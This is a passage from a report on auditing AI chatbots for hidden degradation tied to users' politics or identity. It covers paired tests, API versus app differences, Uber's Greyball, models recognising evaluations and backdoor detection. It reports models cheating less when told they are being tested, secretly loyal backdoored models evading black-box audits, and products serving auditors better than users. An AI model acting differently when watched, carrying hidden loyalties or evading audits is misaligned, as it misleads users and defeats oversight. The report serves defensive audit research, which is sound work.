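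The refusals are harder to reconcile, because a refusal rate of 45% should be obvious even in a small test. In some of the programming problems, gersonkroiz told DeepSeek that it was working for a company that promoted Falun Gong's ideology and wanted to take over its Chinese competitors. The model still did the work, and began to refuse only when the prompt linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

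CrowdStrike's results may have failed to replicate because copies of DeepSeek-R1 don't all behave alike. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China differed from those of the comparison models in all ten categories, but the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not show this difference. An auditor who uses another company's copy might therefore miss behaviour that appears in the original. But this experiment was about political answers, and gersonkroiz warns that the methods may explain the failure to replicate, since CrowdStrike left out many details and the people who tried to repeat its work had no security background.

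### Code for different kinds of developer

The September 2026 experiment by Gupta and colleagues found no pattern in security flaws, despite comparing more than 35,000 programs. Its 18 fictional developers were women, men or non-binary people from Brazil, India or Spain, with one or seven years' experience. The researchers tried five ways of describing the developer in the prompt and chose the one that made the models mention the developer's background most, so less prominent information may have weaker effects.

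Gemini 2.5 Pro solved fewer problems for each of the 18 developers than with the plain prompt, by an average of 1.54 percentage points, while GPT-OSS-120B solved more for each of them. GPT-OSS-120B's success rate rose from 36.7% with the plain prompt to an average of 41.2%, and all 18 improvements were statistically significant after correction.

Much of GPT-OSS's apparent improvement may come from finishing more answers. The published percentages match a count out of all 1,055 problems, so unfinished answers counted as failures. The model left 275 answers unfinished with the plain prompt, but an average of only about 203 for each developer described in the prompt. Among finished answers, it succeeded in 387 of 780 (49.6%) with the plain prompt and about 435 of 852 (51%) with a developer described, which reduces the gap from 4.5 points to about 1.4. This comparison isn't fair either, because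 the model finished different problems under different prompts, but it casts doubt on whether describing the developer helps the model program.

The researchers checked the programs for security problems with a scanner called Bandit. It raised 40 warnings in 20,045 programs from Gemini, all minor, and 916 in 16,117 programs from GPT-OSS, all but eight minor. The GPT-OSS warnings weren't concentrated in any one type of developer's programs.

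This does not necessarily conflict with CrowdStrike's result, because the studies used different models, signals and tasks. Being Brazilian or a junior developer doesn't make someone an opponent of the Chinese government. Gupta and colleagues also used contest problems, which typically ask for a short program that reads some input and prints an answer, with no passwords or login page to protect. CrowdStrike chose tasks such as web development and cryptography, where careless work easily leads to security flaws. Contest problems would hardly show whether a model takes less care over security for some developers.

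### Accuracy for less experienced users

The same data provide a partial check on Poole-Dayan and colleagues' finding that older models were less accurate for users with little education or limited English. Having little programming experience isn't the same as having little education, but both make a user seem less knowledgeable.

Averaged across Gupta and colleagues' figures, Gemini's solve rate was 65.4% for junior developers and 66.5% for senior ones. It solved fewer problems for the junior in eight of the nine pairs matched by nationality and gender. GPT-OSS solved 40.9% for juniors and 41.5% for seniors, and did worse for the junior in seven pairs. These differences are small, and the experiment ran each prompt only once per problem, so chance may explain much of them. But both models did worse for juniors on average, and a description of the user's experience shouldn't affect whether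 a program passes its tests.

Gemini's code for juniors also scored worse on maintainability than its code for seniors. Some of this may be appropriate, because a beginner may want a longer program with more explanation, but that doesn't justify a wrong answer. Both models now have newer versions, which may behave differently.

GPT-OSS mentioned the developer's nationality in 70.1% of its written reasoning but in only 16.7% of its final answers. An auditor who read only the answers would wrongly conclude that the model had mostly ignored nationality.

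### Refusals that follow the user's politics

*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) was the first large study of politically selective refusals. It is now mainly of historical interest because it tested GPT-3.5, then the free version of ChatGPT. The researchers sent the model more than 225,000 requests. Each conversation began with a short biography in which the user revealed their politics, age, gender, ethnicity or favourite football team. The user then asked for something the model sometimes refused, such as an argument for nationalising all major industries. A second model, GPT-4o, classified each reply by whether it did what the user had asked, with a change of subject counted as a refusal.

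| Request | Refused for conservatives | Refused for liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 44% | 76% |
| Left-leaning | 68% | 40% |

The model refused more often when the request conflicted with the user's politics. A liberal student preparing the conservative side of a school debate would have got less help than a conservative with the same assignment. If the two kinds of request were equally common, the overall refusal rates would be 56% for conservatives and 58% for liberals, so an auditor who pooled the requests would see almost no difference between the groups. These rates are higher than in normal use because the researchers kept only requests that the model had refused for some sample users and not for others.

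The study's other requests asked for restricted information, such as how people cheat on tests, rather than for political content or help with everyday tasks. Average refusal rates for liberals and conservatives didn't differ significantly on these requests (p = 0.18). But the effect of ideology varied significantly from one question to another, so the similar averages don't show that ideology had no effect. The model apparently refused liberals more often on some questions and conservatives more often on others.

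To find out whether the model inferred politics from other details, Li and colleagues compared patterns of refusal. Let *r* be the list of refusal rates that one user gets across all the requests, and let *r*₍C₎ and *r*₍L₎ be the average lists for declared conservatives and liberals. Their measure is

conservatism = ρ(*r*, *r*₍C₎) − ρ(*r*, *r*₍L₎)

where ρ is the correlation, which is 1 when two lists rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. A high score means that the model refused this user on much the same requests as it refused conservatives.

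The scores broadly followed how real groups vote. The model treated older users as more conservative than younger ones, and men as more conservative than women. Among the Latin American biographies, the Cuban one got by far the most conservative treatment, and Cuban Americans lean Republican. Across the football league's teams, how conservative a team's real fans are had a correlation of 0.42 with how conservative the model treated users who supported it as being, which accounts for a little under a fifth of the variation between teams.

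Inferred politics can't explain all of these results. Fans of the Los Angeles Chargers were refused most often, whether they made left-leaning requests, right-leaning requests or requests for restricted information. The biographies may be part of the reason, because ChatGPT wrote them and there were only five for each identity. When the researchers generated a second set for one ethnic group, refusals of requests for restricted information changed significantly, but refusals of political requests did not.

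### Six assistants and the same question

Timoneda's September 2026 experiment used much newer systems and a more natural conversation. The simulated user greeted the assistant, revealed a view over several messages, and then asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal. The user pressed twice for a direct answer but never hinted at which answer they wanted. Timoneda set the topics, scripts and main comparisons in a plan before collecting any data, and ran 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and identity.

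The table shows the results for abortion. A stance of 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases.

| System | Answers without a position | Lowest and highest average stance across user groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate for all groups |
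| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

Most of the stances are based on the minority of answers that took a position, so they are less certain than the refusal rates. The systems' behaviour also varied by topic. Claude took positions on abortion mainly when answering strong conservatives, but on Catalan independence it declined 96% of the time without favouring either side. An auditor who tested only one topic could easily draw the wrong conclusion about a product.

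The climate questions are a better test of quality because they have a well-established answer. Gemma took a position in 96 to 100% of its answers to most users, but in only 52% and 58% of its answers to the two groups of climate sceptics. When it did take a position, it agreed with the scientific consensus. Grok scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the consensus when it had no information about the user. It answered everyone, but between 22% and 31% of its answers to sceptics wrongly said that warming was mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. In both cases the user had been talking about climate change, so the signal was relevant to the conversation, unlike a complaint about the government before a request for dinner plans.

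Timoneda's control topic was whether pineapple belongs on pizza. All six systems shifted towards the user's taste, including those that took almost no positions on abortion. Those systems can evidently adapt to a user, so their taking so few positions on abortion must depend on the topic. In the abortion conversations, the simulated users later asked about gun control, which they hadn't mentioned before. Only Grok's answers shifted towards the politics implied by the users' views on abortion.

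xAI's system changed considerably between releases. Timoneda had saved conversations with Grok 3 from February 2026 that used the same script as the July test of Grok 4.3. After the second push for an answer, Grok 3 took a position on abortion for 56% of strong liberals and 68% of moderate ones, and hardly ever for strong conservatives. Grok 4.3 took one for 62% of moderate conservatives and 32% of strong ones, and was more willing than Grok 3 to answer conservatives overall. It also stopped moving towards liberals while continuing to move towards conservatives. If refusals count as a neutral 5, the average stance went only from 5.10 to 4.72, so a test that tracked the average would have missed most of the change.

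The February conversations were not part of the preregistered plan, and only one judge model scored this comparison. Nobody can repeat the older half of the comparison because Grok 3 is no longer available. Timoneda can't tell whether xAI intended the change.

### Refusals by language and topic

A user's language can affect a chatbot's answers as much as their stated views. Timoneda cites a 2025 study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. Speaking Russian doesn't imply a particular opinion of Putin, but a rule that depended on language would deny answers mostly to people from particular countries without mentioning politics.

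Tests of Chinese models have mostly compared how they handle different topics. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a ten-question test on Taiwan's sovereignty, given in Chinese and English, which all six Chinese models failed. MiniMax M2 passed five questions in Chinese and six in English, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Max passed none in either language. R1 did worse than DeepSeek's older, less advanced chat model, which passed five in Chinese. R1's written reasoning included a reminder to convey the One China principle. Ten questions are too few for fine comparisons between models.

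The experiment with Amazon's copy of R1 also included 100 questions on sensitive subjects in US politics. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* reports that neither version of R1 differed significantly from the other models on these questions, so the divergence on Chinese subjects doesn't reflect a general difficulty with politics. Because most of the comparison models were Western, the test can show that R1 is unusual among them but not which answers are neutral.

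These differences depend on the question rather than on who asks it, as with the pamphlet about Thailand's king. The two are hard to separate in CrowdStrike's prompts, because the sensitive topic was the customer's name.

Results can also depend on which version of a product an auditor tests. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two layers of control in DeepSeek's official app, with training that makes the model avoid certain subjects and server filters that can interrupt or overwrite its output. Other groups have altered the public weights so that the model answers politically sensitive questions, with little loss on standard tests. The name DeepSeek-R1 can therefore refer to the app, the original weights, a copy on someone else's servers or a modified version, and a result for one may not hold for the others.

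A refusal can look like a technical fault. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an AI agent was explaining research into DeepSeek's censorship when its reply stopped with the message "An unknown error occurred". Either a filter or an ordinary fault could have caused this, and the user had no way to tell which. Auditors who discard every reply with an error message could therefore discard the refusals they are looking for.

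### Everyday tasks

The main tests differ in what they varied and what they asked for.

| Test | What differed between users | Request |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | The organisation, place or group the code was for | Programs |
| Gupta and colleagues | Nationality, gender and experience | Programs |
| Li and colleagues | Politics, demographics and football team | Political arguments and restricted information |
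| Timoneda | Views on the topic of the question | Positions on five topics |

None of the four tests gave a current consumer product an ordinary task from users who differed only in their politics. CrowdStrike's came closest, but its political signal described the customer rather than the user, and the model it used dates from January 2025. The users in Timoneda's pizza test revealed their taste in pizza, not their politics. The Princeton audit used real ChatGPT accounts, but it asked about the election instead of giving an ordinary task.

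An older experiment, which Gupta and colleagues summarise, combined political affiliation with tasks that have right answers. It covered 24 sets of reasoning problems and 19 identities, and 80% of the identities produced measurable bias in GPT-3.5. But the experiment told the model to play a person with each identity. Worse answers when the model plays a conservative don't necessarily mean that it would give conservative users worse answers.

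Everyday tasks deserve more attention than they have had, because users would least expect politics to matter there. They may also be more useful to test than difficult benchmarks. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, both models mentioned the developer's background less often as the problems got harder, and the researchers warn that studies using only hard problems may underestimate such effects.

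An auditor could build the missing test mostly from existing material. Timoneda's scripts reveal a user's politics naturally, and all six systems correctly placed those users on a scale from conservative to liberal. The auditor could keep the opening messages and replace the question about abortion with a request for a week of nut-free dinners or an explanation of an electricity bill. The test would need more than Timoneda's 50 conversations per identity, however, because with that many the auditor could reliably detect a rise in dangerous dinner plans from 2% only if the rate reached about 18%.

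## Testing real accounts, and products that recognise the auditor

Most of the tests described so far used an API or a model's published weights. An API is convenient because a program can send thousands of requests cheaply and the auditor can control most of the settings. But people usually ask for dinner plans through an app or a speaker, where a hidden condition could depend on information that an API request never contains. And if the company can recognise an auditor's requests, it can make sure they get good service.

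### The API and the app

An API request may bypass the app's system prompt, memory, filters and router. CITP points out that even with memory switched off, a chatbot often has access to the user's full name, general location and usage records.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the website. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. The researchers tried to reproduce the website's behaviour by adding publicly circulated system prompts and changing the API's settings, but this did not reliably close the gap. Companies don't disclose exactly which version of a model answers on the website, so a different version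 may explain part of the gap.

If the app is 3.4 points worse than the API for everyone, D is the same whether it is measured through the app or the API. But an API test would miss a gap that depended on memory or anything else only the app has.

Auditors can't apply a standard correction either, because the difference between app and API changes direction from model to model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a model played users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. ChatGPT-4o's harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, was nearly twice as intense through the API as in the chat interface, while ChatGPT-5's was somewhat worse in the chat interface. Yet OpenAI's documentation presented both API versions as a way to evaluate the models in the app. The study ran only 14 conversations with each model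 through each route, and the two human graders agreed only moderately, but the overall pattern held whichever grader the researchers used.

*Challenges of Auditing* (2026) reports similar reversals for health questions. The API and ChatGPT differed even on single questions without memory, and several differences changed direction when the underlying model changed. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that the APIs for ChatGPT and Gemini did not reproduce the sources users see beside product recommendations.

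Updates can also change a product's behaviour between tests. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. Wang, Baumann and colleagues limited the effect of updates by preparing all their sessions in advance and submitting each question to all of them within seconds. An auditor could do the same with the two halves of a paired test.

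### Three ways into the product

To test what users actually get, an auditor can create accounts, collect past conversations, or ask volunteers to run tests in their own accounts.

| Method | Main cost | What the auditor controls | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh accounts with scripted histories | Subscriptions and the time to build each history | The identity, the history and the request | Little risk, because the users are invented |
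| Donated chat logs | Cleaning and sorting the logs | Only which logs to analyse | High risk, because logs can reveal almost anything about the donor and other people |
| Tests inside volunteers' accounts | Recruiting people and building the software | The request and some settings, but not the user's politics or history | Some risk, because answers can draw on private memories |

Fresh accounts come closest to the paired tests described earlier. Wang, Baumann and colleagues used 11 paid accounts and opened a clean browser for every trial. They sent no more than 150 questions in three hours, partly to avoid triggering the websites' bot detection. At that pace, the 2,400 requests in the proposed smart speaker test would take two days, not counting the conversations needed to build each identity. Wang, Baumann and colleagues also switched off memory, which an audit of political treatment would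 have to leave on. The Kirgis team worked even more slowly because research assistants pasted each of the 560 user turns into the chat interface by hand.

Even then, a week of scripted complaints won't trigger a condition that needs months of conversation.

Some chatbots let users download their past conversations, so users can donate logs containing months of conversation to researchers. Critics and supporters will have asked for different things, so an auditor who compares their logs can't attribute a difference in quality to politics. The logs are more useful for building other tests. For example, an auditor could replay a donated history in two fresh accounts, changing only the political remarks. If the logs predate the audit, the company also can't have recognised the test and improved its answers.

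People tell chatbots about their health, and about relatives and colleagues who never agreed to take part in a study. Removing names is not enough, because models can infer personal details from the remaining text, as Staab and colleagues found with anonymised Reddit comments. A safer method would be to score the conversations on the donor's own computer and send the researchers only the scores.

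Tests in volunteers' accounts combine real histories with a fixed request. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini ask the chatbots a fixed set of questions from their own accounts. The results differed meaningfully from tests without personalisation. But the auditor can't assign political views to volunteers at random, and those views are correlated with their jobs, regions and other details in their histories. Comparing each account with itself, as the Princeton researchers did, solves part of this problem.

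### The Princeton audit

CITP ran its audit from October 31 to November 3, 2026, in the last days before the midterm elections. Its 160 participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. They first answered a survey about their party, ideology and voting plans, and the researchers never shared those answers with ChatGPT. They then installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own ChatGPT accounts and recorded the responses. The questions, such as "How have the tariffs affected the country?", covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice.

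The extension sent each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two judge models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Neither judge was told whether the answer was personalised.

The repeated questions showed how much the slant varied by chance. If P is the slant of a personalised answer, and N₁ and N₂ are the slants of two answers without memory, the main result is approximately

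E|P − N₁| − E|N₁ − N₂| = 0.12 standard deviations

Switching memory on changed the slant more than asking again did (p < 0.001). The effect is small, roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. This measure would also rise if memory made the answers more erratic without favouring anyone, so the direction of the change matters too. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party (p < 0.05). The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the sources and tone didn't differ substantially, so the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised.

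CITP warns that these results are preliminary and may change. They measure slant rather than quality, so they are evidence of accommodation but don't show worse service.

Participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part. The researchers then used software to remove sensitive information. This protects participants well, but it could distort a test of quality if critics hid more of their answers than supporters did. To reduce that risk, the extension could score each answer before the participant edits it and send the score separately.

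The same design could measure degradation if participants asked for nut-free dinner plans or short computer programs instead of election information. For each group, the auditor would calculate how much quality falls when memory is switched on, then compare the groups:

D(memory) = E[Q(off) − Q(on) | critics] − E[Q(off) − Q(on) | supporters]

A positive number means memory worsens answers more, or improves them less, for critics. Comparing each account with itself removes the effect of anything that stays the same in both settings, such as the user's subscription. The comparison doesn't prove that politics caused the gap, because saved memories can also reveal a user's education or region.

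The calculation also misses some conditions. If the company has marked an account as belonging to a critic, the mark may affect service equally whether memory is on or off, and its effect would cancel out. The auditor should therefore also compare critics with supporters while memory is off. Those groups differ in many ways, so a gap between them would justify a test with fresh accounts but would not be a finding in itself.

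An audit of this size could detect only large effects. Suppose 80 critics and 80 supporters each ask for a dinner plan twice under each setting, and 2% of plans normally contain nuts. The audit would have an 80% chance of detecting a problem only if memory raised the rate for critics to about 11%. With six tasks that fail equally often, the rate would have to reach about 5%. These figures are optimistic because they treat all the answers from one account as independent.

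### Uber's false app

All these methods depend on the product treating test requests like any others. Uber, the ride-hailing company, used a tool called Greyball to treat such requests differently.

Uber began operating in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without a permit. City officials posed as customers to collect evidence, but Uber had tagged their accounts and was showing them a false version of the app. Its map showed cars approaching, some of which did not exist. On December 5, one official booked four rides in half an hour outside a concert hall, and all four drivers cancelled, according to the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017).

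The New York Times' *How Uber Deceives the Authorities Worldwide* (2017) describes how Uber identified officials. The company drew digital boundaries around government offices, looked for people who often opened and closed the app nearby, and checked whether their credit cards were linked to institutions such as police credit unions. Because officials sometimes bought dozens of cheap phones to create new accounts, Uber employees went to local shops and looked up the device numbers of the cheapest models. If these clues weren't enough, they searched social media.

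Uber tagged 17 accounts in Portland, at least 16 of them belonging to government officials, and denied them 29 rides over two weeks. The Portland Mercury reports that 26 of the 29 requests came from one account. City officials knew about the cancelled rides at the time and described some of them in a court filing. But Greyball, the program behind the denials, became public only in March 2017, after four current and former employees spoke to The New York Times and provided documents. At least 50 people at Uber had known about it, and the company's legal team had approved it.

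Uber said the wider programme denied rides to people who broke its terms of service, including those planning to attack drivers and "opponents who collude with officials on secret 'stings'". Within days it announced a ban on using Greyball against local regulators (DW, *Uber bans secret deception tool*, 2017). When Portland investigated, Uber declined to hand over the software or its internal user guide, according to Willamette Week's *Uber Declined to Provide "Greyball" Playbook or Software* (2017).

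Greyball gave officials worse service so that they couldn't gather evidence. The maker of a product that discriminates against critics would want to give auditors better service than critics, as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran more cleanly during emissions tests. Either way, the company has to recognise the tester first. If a product recognises a fraction *w* of an auditor's requests and serves those fairly, then

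measured gap = (1 − *w*) × D

When *w* is one half, the auditor needs about four times as many responses. When *w* is 1, no number of responses is enough.

### When the model recognises a test

Uber needed staff and data to identify officials, but a language model may recognise an auditor from the wording of a request, even if nobody at the company intended it to.

Törnberg and Schimmel asked models who was probably sending their political survey questions. In 94% of 353 responses, the models guessed a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. In another test, the models had to choose the answer the asker wanted to hear. When the asker gave no identity, the models chose the option Democrats favoured 75% of the time. This rose to 87% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat and fell to 19% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican.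 The left-leaning answers in standard audits may therefore be partly tailored to a presumed academic.

The evidence for this is suggestive. When the asker claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI, the share of answers closer to Democrats' changed by no more than 5 points in any model. The models may have already assumed they were talking to a researcher, or they may have ignored the introduction. Törnberg and Schimmel also acknowledge that a model's stated assumptions may not be what drives its answers. The study measured opinions, so it doesn't show that models do more careful work for researchers.

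Newer models often notice that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, warned that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of US models within months.

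A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic used tools that inspect a model's internal activity to look for cases where the suspicion did affect behaviour. It found evidence linking awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of how the behaviour changed, or by how much.

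peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured one such change. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, it cheated 7% of the time. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and this comparison used a single task, so peralice calls the findings tentative.

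In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested did not significantly change its results, but telling it a purpose for the test shifted them substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether that purpose was correct. A test can therefore make a product look worse as well as better, and hiding an audit's purpose may matter more than hiding that it is an audit.

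These experiments gave AI agents staged problems, which are easier to recognise as tests than a parent's request for a week of dinners. None of them measured how often a model suspects that an ordinary household request is a test.

### Making the audit harder to recognise

An auditor can start by making requests look natural, for example by taking wording from donated logs and placing test tasks among everyday questions. The wording can also vary between pairs, so that the company doesn't see one sentence thousands of times. These steps don't help if the product identifies auditors by their accounts rather than by what they write.

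Ordinary phones, payment cards and home internet connections make accounts harder to identify, but they also make the experiment less tidy. Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent all their requests from one network so that differences in location couldn't affect the results, which would also have made the requests easier to group together. A reasonable compromise is to use the same type of device and connection within each pair and vary them between pairs. New accounts would still look new, though. A company could wait until an account was a year old before making its service worse, and an auditor might then need volunteers' existing accounts to detect it. (Creating invented accounts may also break a company's terms.)

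The company shouldn't know when the audit will happen, or it could clean up a system prompt just for it. Unannounced tests spread over several months would have a good chance of catching this, but they won't catch a product that recognises each test request as it arrives.

Using many independent testers makes it harder for a company to identify them all. In Portland, Uber could block most of the recorded requests by identifying one account. If 29 residents had each requested one ride, it would have had to identify all 29. Volunteers with no connection to a regulator are even harder to identify from their payment cards or locations. But if they all install the same extension and send the same questions in the same four days, the company may notice the pattern and exempt the whole group. Asking volunteers to type the requests themselves on different days would make the pattern less obvious,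 but it would also lead to more mistakes and missing answers.

### Comparing test results with what users get

Once Uber was operating legally, Portland checked whether it was still evading inspectors. For some inspections, officers booked a ride through the app, which would have let the company recognise them and send its best drivers. For others, they walked up to drivers waiting at the airport. Both groups of drivers failed similar checks at similar rates. The Portland Bureau of Transportation found no evidence of evasion after April 2015, but cautioned that it is "inherently difficult to prove a negative".

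An AI auditor can similarly compare official test access with ordinary accounts. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor with only one official access point can't detect a company that uses a fair model there and a different one for its customers. The audit shows only that the model at that access point is fair. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) considers a company that shows the auditor a fair model and replaces it after the audit.

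This is a problem for proposals to give researchers special access. *Challenges of Auditing* asks regulators to require APIs that let researchers test the same route that consumers use. Such an API would make large audits of memory and other app features much easier, but the company would know that every request came from a researcher. Auditors would still need a smaller sample from ordinary accounts to check whether the answers match.

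They could also plant requests whose normal answers they already know. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) analyses a company that hides unfair treatment by changing some of its answers during an audit. If it changes *m* of *n* answers and the auditor has planted *k* known ones among them, the chance of catching at least one change is

1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)ᵏ

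Suppose the audit has 1,000 requests from critics and 1,000 from supporters. To hide an 8-point gap, the company has to change about 80 answers. The auditor has an 87% chance of catching this with 50 planted requests and a 98% chance with 100. If only 50 of the requests came from critics, the company could hide the gap by changing about four answers, so both groups should be large.

The formula assumes that the company can't tell which requests the auditor has planted, and that a changed answer is easy to recognise. It suits systems that give fixed answers, such as approving or refusing a loan. With a chatbot, the auditor has to know what range of answers is normal. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) sets the same requirement for cases where the company can recognise every test request. If volunteers who criticise the government got nuts in 10% of their plans, and identical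 requests sent through the research API with similar histories got them in 2%, about 134 answers from each source would usually be enough to reveal the difference.

Comparing volunteers' real accounts with the auditor's invented ones works only if their histories are similar and the company doesn't recognise the volunteers. If the histories differ, the accounts may get different answers for reasons unrelated to politics. If the company recognises the volunteers as well as the invented accounts, both sets of accounts will get the same good service, and the auditor will need evidence from inside the product or the company.

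## Searching a model for a condition nobody has named

Paired tests find only the conditions an auditor thinks to test. Suppose a product gives worse service only to people who criticise the government, belong to a trade union and keep bees. An auditor who tests these signals one at a time will find nothing. A list of 30 possible signals has 4,060 combinations of three. Testing each combination with 411 responses, enough to detect a gap as large as the one CrowdStrike reported, would take about 1.7 million responses. At the usual 5% significance level, these tests would also produce about 200 false alarms, and using a Bonferroni correction to prevent them would increase the total to about 5.8 million responses.

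A different search order sometimes requires far fewer responses. The auditor can put all 30 signals into one user's history, check that the service gets worse, and then remove the signals one at a time to see which removals restore it. That takes 31 sets of responses, or about 13,000 responses. This doesn't always work, because some signals contradict each other and can't all belong to one believable user, and because a condition may require that a signal is absent.

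Either way, the search covers only the signals on the auditor's list. If the trigger is beekeeping and the list doesn't include it, collecting more responses won't reveal it. A list of written signals also leaves out the user's voice, which Krčo and colleagues showed can be a trigger even though it doesn't appear in a transcript.

### Black-box audits of a secret loyalty

An experiment with secret loyalties shows that an outside audit may find little when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to favour one politician, but only in conversations that met a certain condition. The models did so in about 70% of conversations that met the condition and in at most 2.5% of similar ones that didn't.

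The researchers then audited the models with five static techniques, which use prompts written in advance. In one, they asked the model about its loyalties, and in another, they wrote the beginning of its answer for it. Every technique had a detection rate of 0% when the auditor didn't know which politician was involved, even if the auditor knew the condition. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the rates on the main models ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the technique. Each rate came from only 30 responses.

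These techniques mostly try to expose a model's hidden behavior. They don't compare the service two users get, so a paired test with the right condition might do better. But to find that condition, an auditor might have to try every plausible condition with every plausible politician. Lamerton and Roger suggest about 20 automated conversations for each pair. With 50 conditions and 100 politicians, that makes 100,000 conversations, and they consider such a search too expensive even for a moderately long list.

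Screening the training data worked better. The researchers had another model rate how concerning each conversation was in samples of 100 training conversations. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned examples. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. These counts are small, but a single suspicious example can be enough to start an investigation. But outsiders rarely have the training data, and slightly careless dinner plans would probably look less alarming than the examples in this experiment.

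### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

An auditor with white-box access can look for unusual activity inside the model as well as unusual answers. Outsiders can do this only if the maker publishes the weights or gives them access, and they also have to confirm that the product runs the same version.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) presents a method that works without knowing the trigger or the payload. The auditor runs roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect model and records its activations in each layer, or stage of processing. The auditor then trains a public model, believed to be clean, until its activations on the same prompts match the suspect's as closely as possible. Because ordinary prompts rarely contain the trigger, the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but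 not its hidden behaviour.

Finally, the auditor runs a broader set of prompts through both models and scores each prompt x by the mismatch:

s(x) = Σ_ℓ ‖h_ℓ(x) − g_ℓ(x)‖

Here h_ℓ(x) is the list of the suspect's activations in layer ℓ at the end of the prompt, and g_ℓ(x) is the corresponding list for the imitator. The double bars give the distance between the two lists, and Σ adds up the distances over all layers. A second version of the score compares only the directions of the two lists. A high score means that the suspect is doing something the imitator did not learn.

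The auditor doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because similar prompts also score highly. One test model produced a quote from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that were about Harry Potter but expressed no obsession scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, and prompts that expressed an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 standard deviations above it. An auditor who saw both groups near the top of a list could guess the condition.

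Another test model favoured redistributing wealth only when the user both claimed a federal affiliation and asked for a position on policy. Prompts with both signals scored 7.0 standard deviations above average, while prompts that nearly met the condition scored 3.7. This gap was the smallest among the eight backdoored models, so the combined condition was the hardest to distinguish from similar ones.

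The researchers took those prompts from the same kind of material they had used to plant the backdoor, which a real auditor wouldn't have. The auditor would have to use a general collection, such as the 518 groups of prompts that the researchers ranked for every model. They scored each ranking with nDCG, which is 1 when the prompts most closely related to the backdoor all come first. The ranking for the federal backdoor scored 0.62, compared with 0.31 for a random order. Someone reading from the top would find relevant prompts early, mixed with unrelated ones.

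This is encouraging because the method found a condition that combined a claimed affiliation, which is a viewpoint signal, with the subject of the request. But the condition triggered a political slant rather than worse service. A model that starts to plan dinners carelessly only halfway through its answer might show nothing unusual at the end of the prompt, where the method measures.

The method may also fail when the trigger is political. It works because triggers are rare in ordinary prompts, and Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that it fails when the hidden behaviour also occurs on common prompts. Complaints about governments are common, so if they trigger the worse service, the imitator could learn that behaviour too, and the mismatch would disappear. The auditor could remove political conversations from the training prompts, but would then have to guess part of the condition in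 advance. If the signal normally arrives through memory, the test prompts would also need to include a user's history.

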